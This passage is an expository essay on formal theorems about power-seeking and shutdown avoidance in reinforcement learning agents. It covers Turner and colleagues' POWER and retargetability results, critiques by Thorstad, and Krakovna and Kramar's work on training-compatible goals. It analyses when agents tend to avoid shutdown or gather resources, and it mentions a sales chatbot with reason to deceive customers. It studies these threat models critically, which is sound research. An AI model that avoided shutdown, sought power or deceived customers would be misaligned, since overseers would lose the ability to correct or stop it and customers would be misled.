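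The requirement about shared states has the same purpose as the ban on third routes. If the agent could also alternate forever between Coffee and some further state, a new reward at Coffee would also change the average reward for that pattern, so the exchange would affect more than the two sets being compared.

Structured environments often meet the theorem's conditions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move with certainty among three similar rooms. The robot can follow the same long-run patterns of movement in each room, so any two rooms together contain a copy of the third room's patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour ending up in one of those two rooms over ending up in the third.

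Corollary 6.14 is a special case that needs almost no symmetry. A *1-cycle* is a state in which the agent can choose to remain forever, and every terminal state is one. Suppose the agent can settle in a given 1-cycle and in at least one other. Then, under most reward distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be average-optimal as settling in the given 1-cycle. If the agent can also settle in a third 1-cycle, the reverse is false. The proof exchanges the given 1-cycle with one of the others. No RSDs fall outside the comparison, because "that state" and "anywhere else" cover every possibility.

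The five-state coffee robot meets these conditions. Off is one 1-cycle, and Coffee and Tea are two more. For the troublesome reward function with values 1, 1, 1, 0.95 and 0, 8 rearrangements now favour running, 2 favour shutdown and 10 tie.

### From the corollary to shutdown avoidance

Corollary 6.14 only concerns where the agent tends not to stay. For most reward functions, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room will spend the long run somewhere else, but it may well cross the middle on the way. Shutdown is different because modellers usually represent it as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, so the agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such situations.

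Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because it is one state compared with all the others, not because of anything peculiar to being switched off. Coffee is also a terminal state in the five-state world, and the same corollary implies that most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. The corollary applies only where the agent can both enter the shutdown state and avoid it, so it wouldn't apply if an operator could switch the robot off whatever the robot did.

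The Pac-Man example works the same way on a larger scale. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules for how the maze, the ghosts and the player move, but consider every possible reward function instead of the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration of the maze. In the position they discuss, going left leads straight to one such state, while the other directions lead to thousands of other RSDs. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

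Many of those thousands of RSDs may be later deaths, with the maze in a different configuration. The player tends to avoid dying *now* because surviving leaves him many endings to choose from. Treating all deaths as one state would change the number of RSDs.

The corollary guarantees only that the immediate death never wins an orbit, but the actual margin is often much larger. If every non-dominated RSD consists of staying in one state, there are *N* such states, and all rewards differ, then exactly 1/*N* of the orbit favours any given one of them. This is the earlier probability again, but now it holds for each such reward function's orbit, with no assumption about how anyone drew the rewards. (Turner and Tadepalli later proved general lower bounds on such margins.)

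### What a majority leaves open

"Most" allows for ties. If the only outcomes are death and surviving to eat a single cherry, rewards of 10 and 0 favour death in one arrangement and survival in the other. Survival and death are then both optimal for "most" reward functions. The strict conditions in the theorems rule this out by guaranteeing that, in at least one orbit, more arrangements favour survival than death. They can't guarantee this for every orbit, because a function that gives all states the same reward always produces a tie.

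Majorities for separate pairs of states also need not combine into a majority for a whole ranking. By Proposition 6.6, most distributions give Terminal no more POWER than Left, and most give Left no more POWER than Right. Consider the five reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the others, at γ = 0.5:

| State with reward 1 | POWER of Terminal | POWER of Left | POWER of Right |
|---|---|---|---|
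| Terminal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Far left | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Terminal has no more POWER than Left in four of the five rows, and Left has no more than Right in three. Both comparisons hold in only the last two rows, so the full ranking fails for a majority of the orbit. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the members of an orbit that satisfy one comparison may not be the ones that satisfy another.

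A more surprising limit is that seeking POWER can be a detour. One might think that optimal policies seek POWER almost by definition, since POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues refute this with an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The following environment has the same numbers:

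```
Start ── up ──────> Lookout (may stay) ──> Fork
  │
  └───── across ──> Fork ──> East (stays there)
                     │
                     └─────> West (stays there)
```

From the Lookout, the agent can settle in any of three places (the Lookout itself, East or West), so the Lookout's POWER is 3/4. From the Fork, it can settle only in East or West, so the Fork's POWER is 2/3. Going up therefore seeks more POWER. But going up is the best choice only if the Lookout has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise East or West is best, and going through the Lookout delays the agent's arrival by a step.

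The two measures rank the actions differently because POWER depends on how much reward the agent gains or loses, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on which action is better. In two thirds of cases, the agent loses one step's worth of reward by going up, which is negligible if it is very patient. In the remaining third, it gains a better reward forever. Turner and colleagues describe this as a contrast between mean and median. The orbit version of the claim fails too: going up leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, but it isn't optimal for most.

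Theorem 6.13 doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the agent's final destination, not its first action. Its result carries over to the first action only when the available actions lead to sets of RSDs that don't overlap and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common when actions are irreversible, as in the choice between accepting and avoiding shutdown. Going up to the Lookout doesn't qualify, because East and West remain available either way.

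### Randomness, observation and nearly patient agents

The theorems allow for chance, but unequal probabilities can break the symmetry they require. Suppose that Pac-Man's route to the cherry works 90% of the time and his route to the apple 80% of the time, and that he otherwise falls into a pit and stays there. Death by ghost is certain if he chooses it, so its RSD has a single entry of 1. The cherry route's RSD has entries of 0.9 and 0.1, and the apple route's has entries of 0.8 and 0.2. No permutation turns the ghost's RSD into either of the others.

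Most arrangements can then favour the ghost instead. If two of the four final states have a reward of 1, the third 0.95 and the fourth 0, 7 of the 12 possible arrangements favour the ghost and 5 favour trying for the fruit. A sure outcome has an advantage when most rewards are high and only one is very low, because both fruit routes risk ending with the low one. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work.

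Their theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. In most real tasks, the agent can observe only part of the situation, and even very good learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they state that the results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

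An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can also differ from one that is merely very patient. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues have no corresponding result about which actions are optimal, and the five-state coffee world shows why one would be hard to state. For any γ below 1, if the 0.95 in the earlier problematic reward function is replaced with a number between γ and 1, the resulting orbit again favours shutdown by 9 to 7. If γ then rises above that number while the rewards stay fixed, the count becomes 8 to 8. So for every discount rate below 1, some orbit favours shutdown.

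Turner and colleagues conjecture that an optimal agent with γ close to 1 will usually gather resources as a way of gaining power, leaving other agents around it worse off. This is the claim closest to the worry about advanced AI, but they extrapolate it from the theorems and do not prove it. They also say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

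## How the result depends on what counts as a state

The theorems count ways of assigning rewards to states, so the result depends on which situations the model treats as different states. The five-state coffee world has a single state called Off. A more detailed model could split Off according to whether the desk lamp is on, or what the robot did before it shut down. These details may not matter to someone who wants coffee, but they add reward functions to the count and can remove or even reverse the majority that favours keeping options open.

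### Goals that depend on the whole history

Suppose the coffee robot acts twice, choosing left or right each time. At the first step, left means accepting shutdown and right means continuing to run. At the second, left makes coffee and right makes tea if the robot is still running. A Markov decision process gives the agent an action in every state, so formally the robot has a second choice even in Off, though neither action does anything there.

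| First action | Second action | What the robot observes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Off, Off |
| Left | Right | Off, Off |
| Right | Left | Kitchen, Coffee |
| Right | Right | Kitchen, Tea |

Suppose first that the goal depends only on the final state. If the three final states have different values, 4 of the 6 possible orderings favour going right, as in the Pac-Man example.

If the goal depends on the whole history of actions and observations, each row of the table is a separate history, and each first action leads to two of them. Four different values can be assigned to the four rows in 24 ways. The highest value falls on a left row in 12 of these and on a right row in the other 12, so staying on is no longer optimal for most assignments.

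The same holds for histories of any length. If there are *k* actions and *T* steps, and every action has a certain outcome, each first action leads to *k* to the power *T*−1 histories. Exchanging the values of the histories after left with those after right turns every goal that favours left into one that favours right, and the reverse, so as many goals in each orbit favour left as favour right. An agent with a random goal of this kind shows no regularity in its behaviour. Any sequence of actions, even a robot's random twitching, is optimal for a goal that gives 1 to the history in which the agent performs it and 0 to every other history.

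The result changes again if the goal may depend on observations but not on actions. The first two rows then merge, since the robot observes the same thing in both, and running has a majority of two to one. Over more steps, this majority grows quickly. Suppose that after the first choice there are ten mornings, on each of which a running robot makes either coffee or tea:

| What the goal may depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after running | Share of arrangements that favour running |
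|---|---|---|---|
| The last drink, or Off | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| All observations | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| All observations and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

The shares assume that all outcomes have different values. The robot and the kitchen are the same in all three rows. Shutdown leaves the robot with only one possible sequence of observations but does not change the number of action sequences.

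### A log of past actions

Including the history in the state gives the same result when rewards are on states. *MDPs are not subjective*, a post by Alexander Turner, quotes a critic who imagines a student describing every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, the diagram becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches, and all states have equal POWER.

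In the two-step example, the log splits Off into two final states, one with the log "left, left" and one with "left, right". With independent uniform rewards, the state after going left has a POWER of 1/2 without the log and 2/3 with it. The state after going right has a POWER of 2/3 with or without the log.

The log doesn't change what a robot with a given goal will do, so the dispute is about which goals to include in the count. A robot with the coffee function still keeps running, but that function's orbit now includes one that rewards only being off with the log "left, right", which is an odd goal. If we draw one reward each for Off, Coffee and Tea, and ignore the log, running is best two thirds of the time, as before. If we draw a separate reward for every combination of outcome and log, running is best half the time.

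The construction also requires a log that keeps recording choices after shutdown. A security camera in the kitchen would not be enough, because a robot that is off makes no choices to film. If the log stops at shutdown, Off is a single outcome again, while every series of drinks still has its own log. In the ten-morning example, the majority that favours running then rises to 1,024 in 1,025. The majority does disappear if "shutdown" only means locking the robot's arms in a box while the robot goes on choosing and something goes on recording its choices.

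A sufficiently detailed model may record the agent's past actions even if nobody adds a log of them. If the state includes the position and motion of every atom, and the laws of physics are reversible, one can in principle work out the past from the present. Different sequences of actions then lead to different states, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. As long as the agent can't lose its influence on the world, counting states gives no reason to expect one action over another.

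### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and gives shutdown more outcomes than its alternatives. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

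If Dreamland is large enough, the options inside it contain a copy of the options in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, for most reward distributions and at any discount rate.

The coffee robot's Off state can be replaced with a Dreamland of *N* states, any of which the robot can stay in. If all rewards differ and the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, *N*/(*N*+2) of the arrangements of the rewards favour Dreamland. That is one third when *N* is 1 (the original case), half when *N* is 2 and 98% when *N* is 98.

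Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy remedy, which is to tell agents about Dreamland so that most of them go there. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally, then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do. The fact that the diagram represents shutdown as a single state then doesn't show that agents will avoid it. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument.

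The remedy is weaker than it sounds, because a designer deploys an agent with a particular goal, not a whole orbit of goals. When *N* is 98, the coffee function's orbit has 102 members, and 98 of them favour Dreamland, but the original function does not. A robot that wants only coffee will stay out of Dreamland however many states Dreamland has, so telling the robot about it achieves nothing. A defender can therefore accept the count and deny that it provides a remedy. But the original theorem has the same limitation, because the coffee robot would avoid Off whether Off was one state or a thousand.

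A real Dreamland also seems unlikely to have more states than the world outside it, since it would presumably be a program on some computer. An agent that stayed outside might be able to run the same program on another computer. Its options would then include a copy of Dreamland along with everything else, so most reward functions would favour staying out. Thorstad can stipulate that the diagram doesn't allow this, but in a real system an engineer would have to prevent it.

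I think defenders of the result would do better to reply that similar states should have similar values than to accept the remedy, but this reply needs a rule for when two states count as one.

### Who chooses the states

Turner proposes such a rule in *MDPs are not subjective*, where he discusses an example similar to Dreamland. Critics had asked why a state that looks like one ending shouldn't be treated as a million endings that look alike. He answers that designers give an agent a state encoding, such as camera images or game screens, and an action encoding, such as numbers sent to its motors. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these encodings and the behaviour of the world together determine the model.

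The encoding then determines whether Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is one state or "5 googolplex" states. Turner grants that if reward functions could distinguish that many versions of the death, optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die immediately. He thinks that whether they can is a claim that can be tested, and that in Pac-Man they cannot.

This prevents a critic from multiplying states at will, but somebody still has to choose the encoding. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, described extracting a good state representation from raw observations as an art that human designers had so far performed. A designer could encode Pac-Man with only three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and safe. Survival and death would then have one outcome each, so neither would have a majority. That encoding would be useless for learning to play well, while one that included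 an unread blog would add complexity for no benefit. These practical considerations rule out the extremes, but they may leave several reasonable encodings.

For some agents, the state naturally includes a log of what has happened. A sales chatbot, for example, may take the whole conversation so far as its input. If it can keep adding messages after the customer closes the window, every message leads to equally many conversations, so there is no message that most goals over conversations favour. This is compatible with a chatbot that maximises the customer's payments having a strong reason to deceive him, because the count includes every possible goal over text and very few of those goals involve payment.

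### Counting features instead of states

Designers also rarely choose a separate reward for each state, and in a world with a trillion states they couldn't. They reward things they can measure, such as points, touchdowns or cups of coffee. If these measurements, or *features*, are $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_m$, a simple reward function is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \cdots + \alpha_m\phi_m(s).$$

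Permuting the weights α then makes more sense than permuting the rewards of individual states. Suppose the robot can shut down with the desk lamp on or off, so that there are two Off states as well as Coffee and Tea. If we count states, shutting down and running each have two possible outcomes, so neither is best for most arrangements of rewards. If the only features are "off", "coffee" and "tea", the lamp makes no difference, and running is best for two thirds of the arrangements of three different weights. Dreamland also counts as one outcome, however many states it contains, if those states all have the single feature "asleep".

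So the reply that similar states deserve similar values doesn't have to abandon counting, as Thorstad suggests. It can count features instead. But the result then depends on the choice of features:

| Features | Available after shutdown | Available after running | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, coffee, tea | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) | Two thirds favour running |
| Off, on | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Half favour running |
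| Cups of coffee, cups of tea | (0, 0) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | No guaranteed majority |

In the last row, shutdown is best when both weights are negative, meaning that both drinks are penalised. Exchanging the weights leaves both negative, so every reward function in that orbit favours shutdown. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, running is still best three quarters of the time, but this follows from the assumption about signs, not from the symmetry. If a running robot could also make nothing, it would have (0, 0) available too, and shutdown would never be strictly better.

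The original argument still applies when relabelling the states and then measuring the features gives the same result as measuring the features and then relabelling them. Exchanging Off with Coffee meets this condition in the first row, where it is the same as exchanging the labels "off" and "coffee". It fails the condition in the last row, because exchanging the two labels cannot turn (0, 0) into (1, 0).

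A more general condition applies to any set of plausible goals, including goals that aren't weighted sums. Whenever a goal in the set favours shutdown, the swap must turn it into another goal in the set. The set of all reward functions over states meets this condition if the environment has the right symmetry, but a short list of goals that people might write down often doesn't.

### Which goals are likely

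Turning any of these counts into a probability requires a distribution over goals. The easiest one to work with draws each state's reward independently. Under this distribution, a very patient coffee robot prefers running with probability 2/3, as before. The probability falls to 1/2 with a log that continues after shutdown, and to 2/(*N*+2) with a Dreamland of *N* states. This distribution is the most sensitive to how the modeller divides up the world, because it treats each state as a separate thing to care about.

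A second option is to give simple goals more weight. A simplicity prior assigns a reward function a weight of about 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Take a program for a goal that favours shutdown, and add code that swaps the rewards of Off and Coffee. The result is a program for a goal that favours running. If the extra code takes at most *c* bits, then

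$$P(\text{running is best}) \;\geq\; 2^{-c}\, P(\text{shutdown is best}).$$

If *c* is small, goals that favour running therefore have a non-negligible share. With *c* = 10, they are at least 1/1,024 as likely as goals that favour shutdown. But *c* varies between environments, because the added code has to identify the right swap and may have to describe the environment to do so. At *c* = 100, the bound is below 10⁻³⁰. The true share may be far higher, since such goals can be programmed in other ways, but this argument doesn't show that they are the majority.

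The orbit theorems don't either, because the simplicity prior could be one of the exceptions in its orbit. It might well be an exception if the programming language has a very short command for the reward function "1 if off, 0 otherwise".

A simplicity prior seems to weaken the objection from action logs. Specifying one log of a thousand actions usually takes about a thousand bits, whereas "make coffee" takes far fewer. But some goals about logs are also simple, such as always choosing left, so it is unclear how much of the original majority the prior would restore.

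Designers' choices are a third possibility, and the theorems are least informative here. If 90% of owners write the coffee function and 10% write the power-saving function, running is optimal for 90% of robots at γ = 0.9; if the proportions are reversed, it is optimal for 10%. Both distributions are consistent with the theorems. We still have a good informal reason to expect the first kind, because people generally build robots to do things, and a robot that is off can do very little. This is Russell's coffee argument again, which doesn't depend on the number of states.

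An agent may learn a different goal from the one its designer intended. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore assume that the agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

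## Agents that are trained or only partly optimal

The theorems for Markov decision processes compare optimal policies, which real agents rarely find. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the swap argument also works without optimality, for any decision procedure that is what they call *retargetable*, meaning that we can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one by rearranging its parameters.

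### One permutation or several

A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function that gives each outcome a value, and produces a choice. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *f*(*A* | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in *A*. In the Pac-Man example, *A* contains only the ghost, and *B* contains the cherry and the apple.

The procedure is *simply retargetable* from *A* to *B* if a single permutation φ reverses every choice that favours *A*:

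$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta) \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

This is enough to ensure that at least as many members of each orbit favour *B* as favour *A*, which is the kind of majority that Turner and colleagues proved for optimal policies.

A larger majority requires more permutations. The procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if, for each orbit, we can choose *n* permutations that satisfy three conditions whenever we apply them to parameters that favour *A*:

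1. Each permutation produces a parameter that favours *B*.
2. The new parameter is one of those under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

If a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B*, every orbit contains at least *n* times as many parameters that favour *B* as favour *A* (Theorem 3.6).

To prove this, suppose that *k* members of an orbit favour *A*, and apply the first permutation to all of them. This gives *k* different parameters, because a permutation can always be undone. They belong to the same orbit, and by the first two conditions they are allowed and favour *B*. The second permutation gives another *k* parameters that favour *B*, and by the third condition none of them is among the first *k*. After all *n* permutations, we have *nk* different parameters that favour *B*.

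The Pac-Man orbit is an example with *n* = 2. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns the two arrangements that favour death into four different ones that favour survival.

Without the third condition, we could count the same parameter twice. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial procedure to show this. If we list the values in the order ghost, cherry, apple, a procedure of that type might choose the ghost for (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and a fruit for the other three arrangements. Exchanging the ghost's value with either fruit's turns the three ghost arrangements into the same three fruit arrangements. The procedure therefore chooses a fruit no more often than the ghost, although two permutations satisfy the first condition.

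### Satisficers, quantilizers and random choice

Many procedures are retargetable because their choices depend only on the expected utility of each option. If we exchange the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, such a procedure picks the cherry exactly as often as it used to pick the ghost. It is also at least as likely to pick from a set of options as from any subset of it. These two properties are enough to guarantee a majority of at least *n* to one whenever *B* contains *n* copies of *A* and the exchanges leave the full set of options unchanged.

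A *satisficer* is one example. It sets a threshold and picks at random, with equal probabilities, among the options whose expected utility reaches it. A *quantilizer* ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction *q*, using a base distribution that says how likely each option was to begin with. A Boltzmann-rational agent can pick any option, but its probability of picking one grows exponentially with the option's utility. For the six Pac-Man arrangements, the procedures compare as follows:

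| Procedure | Survival likelier | Equal | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, top half, uniform base | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The satisficer treats 10 and 5 as equally acceptable, so it is indifferent between death and one of the fruits in four arrangements. It still meets the theorem's bound, since no arrangement makes death likelier. (The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's own table gives survival two thirds of the arrangements here, but the entries in the table agree with the count above.)

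The random chooser and the procedure that always goes left both ignore their parameter, but only the random chooser is retargetable. It qualifies trivially because no arrangement favours death, so there is nothing to reverse. When the procedure always goes left, every arrangement favours death, and no permutation changes that.

Every procedure in the table except the last picks the ghost a third of the time, averaged over the six arrangements. Replacing a maximiser with a satisficer, in the hope that a less ambitious agent will be safer, therefore doesn't change this average. If a satisficer has a thousand acceptable outcomes and only one involves shutting down, it shuts down one time in a thousand.

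This depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable options. One that considers going left first and takes the first acceptable option would pick the ghost in four of the six arrangements. It would not be retargetable from death to survival, because its choice would depend on the order in which it considers the options as well as on their utilities.

The result for quantilizers has a similar limit. Turner and Tadepalli prove it only for a uniform base distribution and conjecture that it holds whenever each option in *B* is at least as likely under the base distribution as each option in *A*. But a designer could choose a base distribution that favours shutdown. Suppose a robot chooses among Off, Coffee and Tea, and the base distribution gives Off 98% and the drinks 1% each. A quantilizer that samples from the top half then chooses Off at least 96% of the time, whatever the utilities.

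"Power-seeking" is also an odd term for an agent that chooses at random. It fits only because the agent chooses among outcomes and then does whatever is necessary to bring one about. If Pac-Man moved at random, a ghost would soon catch him, but if he picked a final state at random and could navigate to it, he would usually have to survive for a while first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

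### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects treasure. Points are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms.

The analysis begins with the agent's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose each action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one. Of the ways to assign the rewards to the actions, at least four times as many lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose "down". The same holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions for 100 rounds and then keeps the best it found. If it explores at random 10% of the time, it finds the best action with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 0.1/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, so permuting the rewards usually changes what it learns.

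Retargetability suggests power-seeking only when the rewards apply to outcomes that the agent needs options to reach. Suppose that every first action in a game except down kills the player. Most rewards over actions then lead to death, while most rewards over later outcomes make it best to go down and live.

In the main analysis, the reward depends on the screen that the player sees after 1,000 steps. Let $O_{\text{leave}}$ be the set of screens that can appear only if the player has left the first room, and $O_{\text{stay}}$ the set of all other screens that he can reach by then. An agent that brings about the screen with the highest reward is *n*-fold retargetable from staying to leaving, where

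$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|} \right\rfloor.$$

Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate *n*, but they argue that it is very large, because leaving makes many more combinations of rooms, scores and items possible. The player could also leave, come back and finish on a screen in $O_{\text{stay}}$, which adds to the cases in which he leaves.

The guaranteed majority is much smaller for the kind of reward that a designer might write down. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the player holds at the end. If he stays in the first room, he finishes with one key or nothing. If he leaves, he can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet or nothing. Exchanging the key's weight with each of the other three gives a majority of at least three to one for leaving. Negative weights spoiled the count for cups of coffee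 and tea, but they don't here, because the player can also be empty-handed outside the first room. (This assumes that the agent breaks ties at random, since most screens with an empty inventory require leaving.)

An agent can respond to these rewards only if it discovers how to earn them. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room. Its policies stay there whatever the weights, so permuting the weights cannot retarget it to leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can learn to fetch the sword. If it stays in the first room because the key has a higher weight than the sword, swapping the two weights makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better when rewards are rare, to be even more retargetable.

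This argument is about the game and involves no training experiment. Turner and Tadepalli prove the ratios for an ideal reward maximiser and argue informally about DQN and Go-Explore. They speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful algorithm can train agents for many tasks. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning agents were not dangerous because they could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

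The link between competence and retargetability seems plausible, but a competent algorithm can also learn to stay in the first room if the designer rewards only the opening screen. Better exploration makes the result depend more on the reward function, and we cannot infer from the count which reward function the designer will choose.

### Goals compatible with training

A designer normally trains an agent with one reward function, but the agent may learn a different goal. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* therefore counts the goals that one training run could have produced.

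They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They represent a goal as a reward function and call it *training-compatible* if the trained agent's action in every visited state is optimal for that goal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

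Rewards in unvisited states had no effect on training, so permuting them turns one training-compatible goal into another. This allows Krakovna and Kramar to use Theorem 3.6. They consider an agent that arrives in a new state and can either shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to an unvisited terminal state, whose reward the agent collects once. The alternatives lead to other unvisited states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can follow a policy that is certain to keep returning it to them.

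Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for the shutdown state and $r_{\text{rec}}$ the reward for a recurrent state. Let *V* be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to the recurrent state, counting a visit on the next step as 1. This number grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a patient enough agent has *V* > 1. If shutdown is strictly best, it must beat going to the recurrent state and returning to it forever:

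$$r_{\text{off}} > V\,r_{\text{rec}} \geq r_{\text{rec}}.$$

If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth $r_{\text{rec}}$, and the recurrent state is worth at least $V\,r_{\text{off}}$, which is more. The agent should therefore avoid shutdown.

If *n* recurrent states meet the condition on *V*, there are *n* such exchanges. Each gives a different recurrent state the highest reward among the *n*, so no two produce the same goal. By Theorem 3.6, goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least *n* to one, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine suitable recurrent states, this minimum is 90%.

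The bound requires all of the following:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and every training-compatible goal is equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough that *V* > 1 for at least one recurrent state.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters a great deal because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the coffee world of the earlier sections, a robot that was off kept collecting the reward for Off forever. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, shutdown was best with a probability of 35%. If the robot collects that reward only once, the probability falls to about 0.1%, well below the upper bound of one third for two recurrent states. But if the rewards instead lie between −1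 and 0, shutdown is best with a probability of about 96%, because it ends the penalties. Under the earlier convention, subtracting 1 from every reward would not have changed the 35% probability.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly makes walking away less likely, because someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an albino snake either. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn features such as "theft" and apply them to new cases, if imperfectly. An agent that has learned to obey shutdown requests could likewise recognise one in an unfamiliar situation.

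CoinRun supports his objection. When the experimenters moved the coin, they put the agent in states it had never visited. If its goal had assigned arbitrary rewards to those states, it would have had no particular reason to run to the end of the level. It ran there because its training had taught it something general, though not what the designers intended. The example is good evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but it is also evidence that the goal is not drawn uniformly from all those compatible with the agent's training.

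A defender could count features instead of states, but the result would then depend on which features the agent had learned and whether its training had included shutdown. Thorstad agrees that agents may get too little practice with shutdown requests and that more practice could make them safer, but he says this concern does not follow from the theorem. He also points out that Krakovna and Kramar don't claim that such shutdown choices are common, or that they would arise when an agent was about to cause a catastrophe.

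*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might come to treat human override as something to avoid, describes the result as "analytic, not experimental". The result assumes that the agent has some goal compatible with training, rather than that it is optimal for its training reward. According to the paper, whether current systems represent shutdown as something to avoid is an open empirical question.

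*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with agents that do not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. It focuses on how much a new situation differs from the old one, whereas Krakovna and Kramar assume that the two have no reachable states in common.

### Turner's reassessment

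Turner came to doubt that optimal policies were the right thing to study. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want from advanced AI. He has since judged his result about optimal policies practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

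He gave his main reason in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A reward function looks like a statement of what the agent wants, but in training it has a different role. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes the network's weights *w* after each action *a* in state *s* by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s),$$

where α is a step size, *R* is the reward that followed, and the last factor is the direction in which the action becomes more likely. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the action, or discourages it if *R* is negative. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or aim for it. A robot that gets a reward for each cup of coffee might learn to want coffee, but it might instead learn a routine that happens to produce coffee in the training kitchen.

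If Turner is right, a theorem about most reward functions does not automatically apply to most trained agents. The policy that training with a reward function produces may be nothing like the optimal policy for that function. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote, and *The Veto Variable* applies the same caution to Krakovna and Kramar's result.

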